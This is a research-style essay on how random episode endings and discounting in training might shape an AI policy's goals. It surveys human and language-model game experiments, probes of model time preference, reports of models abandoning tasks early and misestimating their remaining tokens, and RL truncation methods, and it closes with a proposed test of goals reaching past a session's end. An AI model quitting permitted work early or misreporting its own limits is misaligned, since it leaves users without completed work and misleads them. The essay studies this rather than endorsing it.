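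Carlsmith describes how a collection of habits could later turn into a goal, if the model reflects on its impulses and decides what it really wants. He doubts that people are a good guide here, since many never reflect in this way and many who do still choose short-term goals. A policy trained with random cutoffs would mostly be reflecting on habits of taking quick rewards over slow ones. It could interpret them as impatience, as indifference to anything after the cutoff, or as caution about a future it cares about in full.

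## How do people and language models act when the end is uncertain?

Economists have ended laboratory games at random since 1978, so they know a good deal about how people respond to the risk that a game will end. More recently, researchers have had language models play the same games. The players in these studies know the odds of an ending or believe they can see one coming. The results therefore show how people and models use that information, but not which goal a policy would form if every cutoff in its training came without warning.

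### Why economists use random endings

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 65 points if they cooperate and 35 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 10. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about points should defect in a single round.

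If the same two people play repeatedly, they can punish a defection in later rounds, but knowing which round is last undermines this threat. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect there. Their choices in the round before then can't change what happens in the last one, so they should defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With a random ending, another round may always follow, so there is no known last round from which to start this reasoning.

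Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.75, so it lasts four rounds on average. The other player uses a strategy called Grim, cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting for good. Cooperating throughout earns 4 × 65 = 260 points on average. Defecting throughout earns 100 points in the first round and 35 in each later round. With three later rounds on average, that comes to 205. If the game continues with probability 0.5 instead, defecting earns slightly more than cooperating, 135 points to 130. The two strategies earn the same on average when the probability is about 0.54.

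Because a hazard is equivalent to discounting, the same threshold applies to players in an endless game who discount by a factor of 0.54 per round. Economists wanted to test theories about such games. They can't run an endless game or choose how patient their participants are, but they can set the probability that a game ends.

The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) traces the method of ending games at random to a 1978 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, in which participants played against a pre-programmed strategy. In the first round, 19% cooperated when the chance of continuing was 0.105, 30% when it was 0.5 and 36% when it was 0.895. In the pair's second experiment, in 1983, the corresponding figures were 18%, 37% and 29%, so cooperation was no longer highest when the chance of continuing was highest.

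Pedro Dal Bó got clearer results in 2005, when he compared random endings with known endings of the same average length. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, which later repeated his design with language models, gives these cooperation rates for his human participants:

| Average number of rounds | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

The first row is a useful check, because a game that continues with probability 0 is a one-round game. In the last row, people played four rounds on average under either rule, but they cooperated 1.8 times as often when they didn't know which round was the last. They could earn nothing after the game ended in either case, so we can tell from their choices that they responded to the hazard, but not whether their goal was bounded or far-sighted.

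Roth and Murnighan's participants played only one game at each probability, while Dal Bó's played several and could learn. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 later papers, and used them to predict what Roth and Murnighan would have found with more experienced players. In people's first game, raising the chance of continuing from 0.105 to 0.895 would increase first-round cooperation only from 49% to 62%, even though they knew the odds from the start. By their fifteenth game, the same change would increase it from 20% to 81%.

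### Playing on after the game has ended

Random endings and discounting are interchangeable in theory, but people may not treat them alike. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared four ways of imitating an endless game with a discount factor of 0.75:

1. After every round, the game ends with probability 0.25. This is the standard method.
2. Players complete four guaranteed rounds, with payoffs that shrink by a quarter each time. After that, payoffs stop shrinking and the game ends at random.
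3. Players complete the same four shrinking rounds, then make one last choice between Grim and always defecting. The payoffs for this choice stand in for the rest of the endless game.
4. Players complete blocks of four rounds. The game can end after any round, but they find out only at the end of the block, and any choices they made after the ending are void.

The block method was new. At these odds, 68% of games end within the first block, and a player's fourth choice counts only 42% of the time. Players who want points should still choose as if the game were running, because their choice has no effect if it is already over. Block random termination is therefore equivalent to the standard method in theory.

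It is also the closest of the four to an unannounced random cutoff, because people keep acting after the ending without knowing it has happened. But they know the odds, and a void round pays nothing. A player with a far-sighted goal would gain no more from such a round than a player with a bounded goal, so both would play the same way.

Participants first played 12 games in which mutual cooperation paid 40 points each. With those payoffs, players can sustain cooperation at any discount factor above 0.29. In the next six games, mutual cooperation paid only 24 points, which raised the threshold to 0.86, so players could no longer sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.75. Cooperation fell significantly under all four methods, as the theory predicts.

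With the method that has one last choice, people's last choice stopped depending on the earlier rounds as they gained experience, so it no longer rewarded cooperation or punished defection. They came to play the first four rounds much as people play a game with a known end. The other three methods kept the incentive to cooperate. The standard method produced the most cooperation, but earlier games influenced people more under it than under the block method.

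When payoffs shrank before the random ending, more people always defected and fewer used Grim than under the standard method. This might mean people respond differently to discounting than to a chance of the game ending, but these games also lasted seven rounds on average instead of four, so the extra length could be responsible. Attitudes to risk are a less likely explanation. Fréchette and Yuksel point out that Sherstyuk and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between people paid for every round and people paid only for the last, even though risk attitudes shouldn't matter under last-round payment.

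### Learning from how long games happen to last

Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, found that the length of people's earlier games affects how much they cooperate, even though people who know the odds of an ending should learn nothing new from that length.

Mengel and colleagues used 103 sessions from data collected by Dal Bó and Fréchette. Everyone in a session played games of the same randomly drawn lengths. The researchers counted a session as having a long start if, among the first third of its games, more than two-thirds lasted at least as long as the median implied by the odds of continuing. In sessions with a long start, people cooperated in the first round of later games 46% of the time, compared with 32% in the other sessions. The gap was still about 10 percentage points after the researchers controlled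 for the odds of continuing and the payoffs.

Early games affected later cooperation at least as much as more recent ones did. A run of long games in the first third of a session raised cooperation in the last third by 12.5 points, and a similar run in the middle third raised it by 8.5, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that some people don't understand or trust the stated odds and estimate the hazard from experience. Another is that they learn which strategies earn the most points. With payoffs of 65, 100, 35 and 10, a one-round game against a Grim player earns 65 points for cooperating and 100 for defecting. In a six-round game, cooperating throughout earns 390 points and defecting throughout earns 275. A few short games at the start could therefore teach people to defect, even if they know that most games will be longer.

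Mengel and colleagues fitted a simple reinforcement learning model to the choices, in which people become more likely to use strategies that have earned high payoffs. They used it to test whether people learned from the lengths that actually occurred or from the average length, and found that the actual lengths mattered. People who know the hazard therefore behave partly like an algorithm that learns only from its past returns. The finding is the closest human parallel to training with unannounced random cutoffs, although it concerns which strategies people use, not what they value.

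Luck in game lengths can also distort an experiment. The studies in the collection used between one and ten sequences of game lengths per treatment, so one treatment could look more cooperative just because its early games ran long. When Mengel and colleagues re-examined three other published experiments, the treatment's effect depended on the game lengths people had experienced.

### Language models that know the odds

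In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from Google and OpenAI in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten fixed strategies, such as Grim. Each tournament started with two copies of every player and ran for five phases, with high scorers becoming more numerous after each phase. The prompt included the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise total score.

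Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player 0. Against a Grim player, cooperation is the better strategy if the chance of the game ending after each round is below one half. At 25%, always cooperating earns 12 points on average and always defecting earns 8. At 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

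| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini died out after the second phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts to the odds and that OpenAI's models are comparatively rigid.

GPT-4o mini's cooperation may have risen to 96% only because matches were shorter. At a 75% chance of ending, the average match has only 1.3 rounds, so about three-quarters of all choices are opening moves. A model that nearly always opens by cooperating, and defects only in reply to a defection, would cooperate more often overall without changing its strategy. Shorter matches cannot explain Gemini's drop from 77% to 2%, because it must have defected on most of its opening moves. Each tournament ran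 only once, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gemini's written reasons suggest that it didn't always correctly weigh the chance that a match would end. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, it cited those odds as a reason to "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term" and defected. Cooperating would have earned it more points over the expected length of the match, because its opponent used a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move.

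The prompt gave Gemini its objective, so the tournaments show that it could pursue a score that stops at the cutoff when told to. They don't show whether anything after the cutoff would affect its choices if it were given no objective.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* used Dal Bó's comparison to test whether uncertainty about the last round affects models as it affects people. The 24 players were four copies of each of six models, and each copy played up to four games per condition. The payoffs were 65, 100, 35 and 10. The table compares the models with Dal Bó's participants in the shortest and longest games.

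| Player | One round, known | One round, described as random | Four rounds, known | Four rounds on average, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 100% | 31% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25% | 63% | 41% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 21% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The models cooperated in 33% of choices on average when the prompt described a random ending with no chance of continuing, and in 16% when it specified one round, although the two games are the same. Raising the chance of continuing from 0.5 to 0.75 barely changed the models' average, but it made people cooperate considerably more. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* concludes that models respond to the mention of future rounds but not to how likely those rounds are.

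That description fits the two Claude models better than the others. Both cooperated far more with a random ending, even when the game couldn't continue. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less in the longer games when the ending was random, and the two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, defected almost every time. The prompt told each model that it was a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, in a research project, so a model could have been predicting what a student would do, which needn't match what it would choose in another role.

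Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may respond quite differently. Even the two Gemini Flash models in the tournaments differed. The older one cooperated only 63% of the time when the chance of ending was 10%, and 47% when it was 25%.

### Measuring and changing a model's patience

Choices in these games depend on guesses about the other player as well as on the future. Offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later measures patience more directly.

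Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured patience with a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices. The questionnaire estimates k in the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay in days. People have a k of about 0.013, so they value a reward 100 days away at 43% of its immediate worth. The models had a k below 0.005, which corresponds to at least 67%.

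These preferences changed when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. A model with 4 billion parameters became less patient, while one with 8 billion became more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measured how far a prompt could shift such choices. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt described a future-oriented decision-maker. Models that handled these prompts correctly also tended to prefer later rewards when they had to decide as an AI system.

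A model's discount rate therefore depends partly on the role it has been given. Like any measured discount rate, it also combines impatience with doubt that the later sum will arrive.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models ignore payoffs that come too late to count. They wrote 960 prompts that offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small open model the study focused on, still chose the larger sum about half the time. Its answer depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

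Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial models respected the deadline in 95% to 100% of cases: the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away. These are the most recent models in this group of studies, and their results show that capable models can give zero weight to a payoff after a stated deadline. But the deadline was part of the investor's problem, not the end of the model's own episode, so the test doesn't show whether the model's own goals stop when its episode ends.

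The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences inside Qwen3-4B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. One method, activation patching, copies some activations from a run with one prompt into a run with another to find which parts of the network change the choice. Several methods pointed to the middle and upper layers, with a particularly strong effect in layer 24.

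They also trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's activations whether it favoured the short or the long term. From these classifiers they derived a direction in the activations and added it while the model was answering, which is called steering. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Steering the other way made the model's free-form answers focus on urgent problems. Very strong steering in either direction made its writing worse.

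The classifiers were most accurate at layer 26, at 99%, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Being able to read a preference at a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the activations there will control it. Many of the same layers carried information about whether a chain of reasoning was reliable, so this part of the network isn't used only for time preference.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their steering evidence suggestive. Even if the effect is real, a shift towards long-term answers could mean that the model gives more weight to later rewards, assigns them a higher probability, or just produces more of the words that people use about the long term. A researcher could separate the first two explanations by steering the model while telling it different hazards.

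### Stopping early because the end seems close

The clearest case of a perceived ending changing how a model works comes from software engineering. Every language model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported an 18% improvement in planning and said the company had to rethink the agent's design because of how the new model behaved.

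Part of that behaviour was a tendency to finish too soon. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is a Very Good Model* quotes a post in which Cognition described how the model summarised its progress and rushed to complete its tasks as it neared its own estimate of its limit. According to the blogger fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, it consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and gave a precise but wrong number.

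Cognition solved the problem by switching on a window of 1 million tokens while capping use at 200,000. The model then appeared to have plenty of room and worked normally, although it couldn't use most of the extra space. As in the earlier test that removes the hazard, a policy that was simply impatient would have kept taking shortcuts, so the shortcuts probably came from a belief about the limit. The result doesn't show whether the model's goal was bounded or far-sighted, because either kind of policy has a reason to finish before a limit that stops its work.

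Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work early in Anthropic's own coding system. Summarising the conversation to free up space wasn't enough, so the engineers started fresh sessions and passed on notes about the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, and the engineers no longer needed the fresh sessions.

Cognition called the behaviour "context anxiety". *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested other models for it using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 4,095 with twelve. All 270 puzzles fitted within the models' token limits, but the models sometimes gave up and said the answer would be too long.

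This accounted for 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66% by DeepSeek R1 and only 11% by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was among the least affected models, even though the behaviour was named because of it. The low figure doesn't contradict Cognition's account, because answering a puzzle in one response is very different from coding for hours.

After each answer, Igbinedion and colleagues asked the model how many tokens it had needed. Models that had expressed worry about length overestimated by 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. The researchers conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up. But they collected the estimates after the answers, so a model that had already called a task too long might have given a high estimate to be consistent.

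They also showed that the behaviour is fairly easy to change. They trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such worries. On seven-disk puzzles, which were not in the training data, the measured worry rate fell from 0.63 to 0.34. On five-disk puzzles, accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, or two more puzzles out of 30. Training on all correct solutions, including the worried ones, reduced five-disk accuracy to 47%, so removing the worried examples seems to have affected more than the model's wording.

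Nobody has established what in Sonnet 4.5's training made it stop early. Its training episodes may have ended at a token limit, with no reward for unfinished work. A model that could tell the limit was near would then be rewarded for finishing in time. Pardo and colleagues' robot dived at the last moment for a similar reason. Unannounced random cutoffs would be a less plausible explanation, because they give no sign that the end is close.

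## What happens when language models are trained with random cutoffs or discounting?

Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses a length limit and one score per response, without random cutoffs or discounting. A few recent studies stop the model's thinking at random lengths or change the discount factor, and show how this affects the model's accuracy, speed and planning.

### One score for every token

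γ is usually set to 1, so the return from every token is the final score, however long the response is. Yang and colleagues note that a γ below 1 would lower the return for longer correct responses and so encourage brevity, but researchers have rarely tried it.

Most reinforcement learning on language models also uses no value function. A popular method called GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. It then makes every token in a response more likely if the response scored above average and less likely if it scored below. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this can reinforce useless steps in a response that happened to succeed.

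When there is no value estimate for the rest of a response cut off at the length limit, choosing between the termination and truncation labels means choosing what score to give the unfinished response.

### How to score an unfinished response

Suppose a model writes ten responses to a maths problem. Four are correct and score 1, four are wrong and score 0, and two hit the limit before giving an answer. The table shows how far each kind of response scores above or below the average, which determines the direction of the update.

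| Treatment of unfinished responses | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Score of −1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Left out of the average and the update | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If unfinished responses score 0, the model can raise its average score by finishing more often, without reasoning any better. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) separates the share of responses that finish from the accuracy of those that do. If 60% finish and half of those are correct, the average score is 0.3. If the model shortens its responses until 80% finish, the average rises to 0.4 with the same accuracy among finished responses. In one of the report's training runs, that accuracy began to improve only after step 100.

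The model also learns nothing from a prompt when every response scores 0, because no score differs from the average. *DLER* (2025) describes prompts for which all 16 sampled responses scored 0, mostly because they were too long. Training therefore concentrates on short, easy problems. *DLER* discards prompts whose responses all score 0 or are all correct, and draws new ones.

A penalty pushes harder towards short responses. *DAPO* (2025) warns that this can punish sound reasoning for being long, and proposes varying the penalty with length instead of treating every overlong response alike. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports on a model trained to judge code. Without length control, its median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 training steps, and the share of aborted runs nearly doubled to 26.6%. With a constant length penalty, the median fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and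 then to 12,900. The average reward peaked at 0.777 when the median was 17,200 but dropped to 0.755 at 12,900, so the trainers switched the penalty on and off in alternating phases.

Leaving unfinished responses out removes the pressure to finish. In the table, an unfinished response does better than a wrong one, so a model that is unlikely to find the answer gains by running over the limit. This could help explain why models trained this way with a 20,000-token limit tended to write longer responses in *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models. Leaving unfinished responses out clearly helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens.

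*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found a similar pattern. Leaving out truncated responses helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000, giving them a negative score led to better results and more concise outputs. This is probably because a short limit cuts off many sound solutions, while a long one mostly cuts off responses that are not making progress.

Trainers can also interrupt the model's thinking and make it answer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) do this with an inserted sentence. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, they add a sentence saying that time is up, and the model answers from whatever it has worked out so far. They used forced interruptions in training runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

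This is an unannounced random cutoff of the model's thinking, but it creates very little discounting. If every point in the range is equally likely, the hazard is zero for the first 10,000 tokens, then starts at 1 in 2,000 per token and rises until the cutoff is certain. A model that finishes thinking within 10,000 tokens is never interrupted, so the cutoff creates no pressure to finish sooner.

### Thinking with a random budget

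Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, use random cutoffs across most of the response. Their method, AnytimeReasoner, trains a model to have a good answer ready whenever someone interrupts it. In the main experiments, the thinking budget was 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the model wasn't told which.

For each question, the model writes its thinking in full, up to 8,000 tokens. The trainer then cuts a copy at each of the four budgets, adds a marker that ends the thinking, samples four answers of at most 128 tokens each, and averages their scores. Weighting these averages by the probability of each budget gives the expected score under a random cutoff, without the noise of drawing a single budget.

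Let $r_j$ be the score at budget $b_j$ and $P_j$ the probability of that budget. Setting $r_0 = 0$, the expected score is

$$\sum_j P_j\, r_j = \sum_j P(b \ge b_j)\,\big(r_j - r_{j-1}\big).$$

The two sides are equal because an improvement at one budget also counts at every larger budget, as long as the answer stays right. Each improvement is therefore weighted by the probability that the thinking lasts long enough to include it. This probability is given by the survival function, so random budgets discount late improvements in the same way that random episode lengths discount late rewards.

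Suppose the four budgets are equally likely and the answer is first correct at the second budget, then stays correct. The scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the average is 3/4. The right-hand side also gives 3/4, because the score improves once, by 1, and the chance of a budget of at least 4,000 tokens is 3/4. If the answer were first correct at the first, third or fourth budget instead, the average would be 1, 1/2 or 1/4. If it were first correct at the second budget, wrong at the third and correct again at the fourth, the average would be 3/4 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/2.

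With four equally likely budgets, the chance that thinking stops at a given budget, if it has lasted that long, rises from 1/4 to 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1, so this discounting isn't geometric. Assigning the budgets probabilities of about 0.25, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.42 would keep that chance at 1/4 for the first three, with the remaining probability going to the last.

Qi and colleagues tried making all budgets equally likely and making each budget's probability proportional to its length. With proportional probabilities, an answer first correct at 4,000 tokens scores 0.9. They also ran their method with only the full 8,000-token budget, which involves no discounting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 maths problems and tested it on five benchmarks. The second column below shows accuracy averaged over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens.

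| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, longer budgets more likely | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equally likely budgets | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Random budgets account for only about a third of the 3.0-point improvement over GRPO across budgets. The full-budget version already gains 1.9 points from training the answering stage separately and from less noisy updates. As the survival function predicts, random budgets improve accuracy under short budgets and barely change it at the full one.

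In a separate test, scoring at several budgets also produced shorter thinking on average than GRPO. Explicit length penalties shortened it too, but they reduced accuracy and made training unstable.

In *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026) changed the method by telling the model its budget. They also adjusted the budgets during training, giving less thinking time to problems the model often solved. With 512 tokens, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 71.8% and 70.1%. The largest gain they highlight, 8.3 percentage points, is two more problems solved out of 24 on a hard competition exam.

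This model can observe its deadline, so if the trainer scores only the final answer, a late answer within the budget earns as much reward as an early one. Rahman and colleagues also score the thinking at earlier points, which still gives their model some incentive to be quick.

### Discounting by the length of the reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit discount factor and no random cutoffs. Their reward for a response is

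$$R = \gamma^{K} c + f,$$

where K is the number of reasoning tokens, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and f is a separate reward for correct formatting. They leave the answer itself out of the token count. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes dropped formatting tags or the zeros at the end of large numbers. They also penalise large departures from a recent copy of the model, since one that shortens its answers too fast can forget how to reason.

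Their theoretical argument uses Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return at every discount factor close enough to 1. Let p be the policy's chance of a correct answer and L the average length of its correct responses. When γ is close to 1, the discounted return is approximately

$$p\,\big[\,1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\,\big].$$

As γ approaches 1, the length term becomes too small to outweigh any fixed difference in accuracy, but it still affects the ranking of equally accurate policies. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average.

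For example, suppose three policies always use the same number of tokens:

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens | Return at γ = 0.9999 | Return at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 80% | 300 | 0.776 | 0.593 |
| Concise | 80% | 200 | 0.784 | 0.656 |
| Hasty | 79% | 100 | 0.782 | 0.716 |

At γ = 0.9999, the concise policy is best, with no loss of accuracy. At γ = 0.999, the hasty policy is best even though it is less accurate. The best policy changes from concise to hasty when γ falls below about 0.99987.

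Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for any finite set of policies. Its value depends on the problem, so in practice they look for the lowest γ that preserves accuracy during training. The theorem applies to the best policy in the set, which training may not find.

In their experiments, discounting usually shortened responses with little or no loss of accuracy. On grade-school maths, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 170 tokens instead of 218, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH benchmark, its responses fell from 491 tokens to 385 and its accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%. On one competition test, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave much shorter responses and its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, but on another its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. The researchers chose each discount factor because it preserved training accuracy, so these results don't show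 that an arbitrary factor would do the same. When they varied γ for a smaller model, low values shortened its responses further but could reduce accuracy.

### Answering early and stopping early

Length discounting and random budgets both make a slow correct answer worth less than a fast one, but they reward extra thinking differently. Suppose a model reaches the right answer at 3,000 tokens in two responses. In one it stops there, and in the other it checks its work until token 7,000 and keeps the same answer.

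With AnytimeReasoner's four equally likely budgets, both responses score 3/4, because both have the right answer ready at 4,000 tokens and above. With discounting at γ = 0.9999, the one that stops scores 0.74 and the one that keeps checking scores 0.50. The scores differ because discounting rewards the model for finishing early, while random budgets reward it for having an answer early, even if it keeps writing. Under random budgets, checking lowers the score only if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Under discounting, the extra length also lowers the score, so checking helps only if it improves accuracy enough to make up for that.

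The difference arises because AnytimeReasoner requires an answer at each cutoff. If the trainer instead stopped the thinking with probability 1 − γ after each token and gave unfinished responses a score of 0, a correct response with K reasoning tokens would score γ^K on average, which is exactly the discounted score. Using random cutoffs to get this score would be wasteful, because at γ = 0.9999 they would interrupt about 39% of responses that need 5,000 tokens.

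The basic policy-gradient updates would also match on average, before GRPO rescales the scores within each group. Because γ^K multiplies the whole response's score, this method keeps the weighting of late steps that common code omits.

### Changing how far credit reaches

In maths problems, a lower γ mainly affects response length. In tasks where one action sets up another, it can also affect how the model plans. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) studied this with a guessing task, where the model has to identify a hidden target and can first pay to use tools that give imperfect clues. In one set of experiments, they rewarded each tool call for the progress it brought, and used γ to set how much later progress counted towards that call's reward.

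They compared the trained models with two decision rules. The knowledge-gradient rule picks the call that helps most right away. Bayesian dynamic programming plans through all the remaining calls and is optimal for the final outcome. With their settings, maximising reward at γ = 0 leads to the knowledge-gradient choices, and maximising it at γ = 1 leads to the dynamic-programming choices.

Suppose one tool adds 0.10 of progress immediately and nothing later, while another loses 0.05 now but lets the next call gain 0.30. The second tool is worth −0.05 + 0.30γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.5.

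As Wu and colleagues raised γ, the models' choices moved from the knowledge-gradient rule towards the full plan, with the crossover between 0.5 and 0.7. Between 0.9 and 0.95, the reward stopped favouring any choice that was bad for the final outcome in their test situations, and raising γ further barely changed the models' behaviour. The task and its limit on tool calls were the same at every γ, so the models' planning changed because earlier choices got more credit for later results.

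They also fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on written descriptions of the task. The model behaved more like the full plan when trained on the final outcome, and more like the knowledge-gradient rule when trained only on immediate progress. Both patterns persisted when the researchers reworded the descriptions.

Credit can also reach past the end of an episode. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained agents to make up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure the environment returned to its starting state, but the agent kept a record of the attempt and wrote notes on what to do differently. Their method, LaMer, adds a share of the reward from later attempts to the return for each action:

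$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return within attempt n from step t onwards, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is a discount factor between attempts, usually 0.6. If the agent succeeds only on its third attempt, actions in the second get 0.6 of that reward and actions in the first get 0.36.

This can make it worthwhile to risk failure on the first attempt. Suppose an agent has two attempts. A direct approach succeeds 50% of the time on each, while an exploratory approach succeeds 30% of the time on the first and 90% on the second. At $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ = 0, the direct approach is better, by 0.5 to 0.3. At 0.6, the exploratory approach is slightly better, by 0.68 to 0.65.

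The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary training method on three tasks: a box-pushing puzzle, Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. Both methods used a 4-billion-parameter model and the same number of attempts per update.

| Task | First attempt, ordinary | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, ordinary | Within three attempts, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
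| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the shop, LaMer's agents did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. We would expect this from agents that give up some success in one episode to do better in later ones, though they also tried more varied approaches in general. The training included practice at writing and using notes, so credit from later attempts can't explain the whole gain. But changing the discount between attempts did affect the results. A value of 0.6 worked best for the puzzle and the shop, and 0.9 worked best for Minesweeper.

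A reset alone therefore doesn't limit the outcomes that training rewards. In Carlsmith's terms, each attempt is an intuitive episode, but the incentivized episode covers all three attempts. A trainer who ends episodes at random and adds up reward across several of them would similarly train the agent to act in ways that increase reward after a cutoff.

### What these experiments leave untested

None of these studies trains a model with unannounced random cutoffs and then tests whether its goals extend past them. The training in AnytimeReasoner and the interruptions used by Khatri and colleagues come closest, but both studies measure only how well the models solve problems. The cutoff also ends only the model's thinking, and the model still answers and is scored. The problem ends with that answer, so there is no later payoff that only a far-sighted model would pursue.

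*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupts models partway through their thinking, but only during testing. It measures whether they still answer correctly and how much more they write. In LaMer, agents can earn rewards after a reset, but training counts those rewards, so an agent that pursues them is doing what it was rewarded for.

A direct experiment would need payoffs that continue after the cutoff but never count in training. For example, a coding agent could start a slow job whose results arrive after its session ends. After training the agent with random cutoffs, the experimenter could tell it which step is the last and see whether it still starts jobs that will finish too late to earn reward.

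To compare decision rules, Wu and colleagues searched for situations in which the candidate rules disagreed most, and fixed that set before looking at the trained model's choices. An experimenter could do the same with bounded, impatient and far-sighted policies. The comparison would identify only the closest candidate, so the experimenter could still mistake a habit that nobody had included for a goal.
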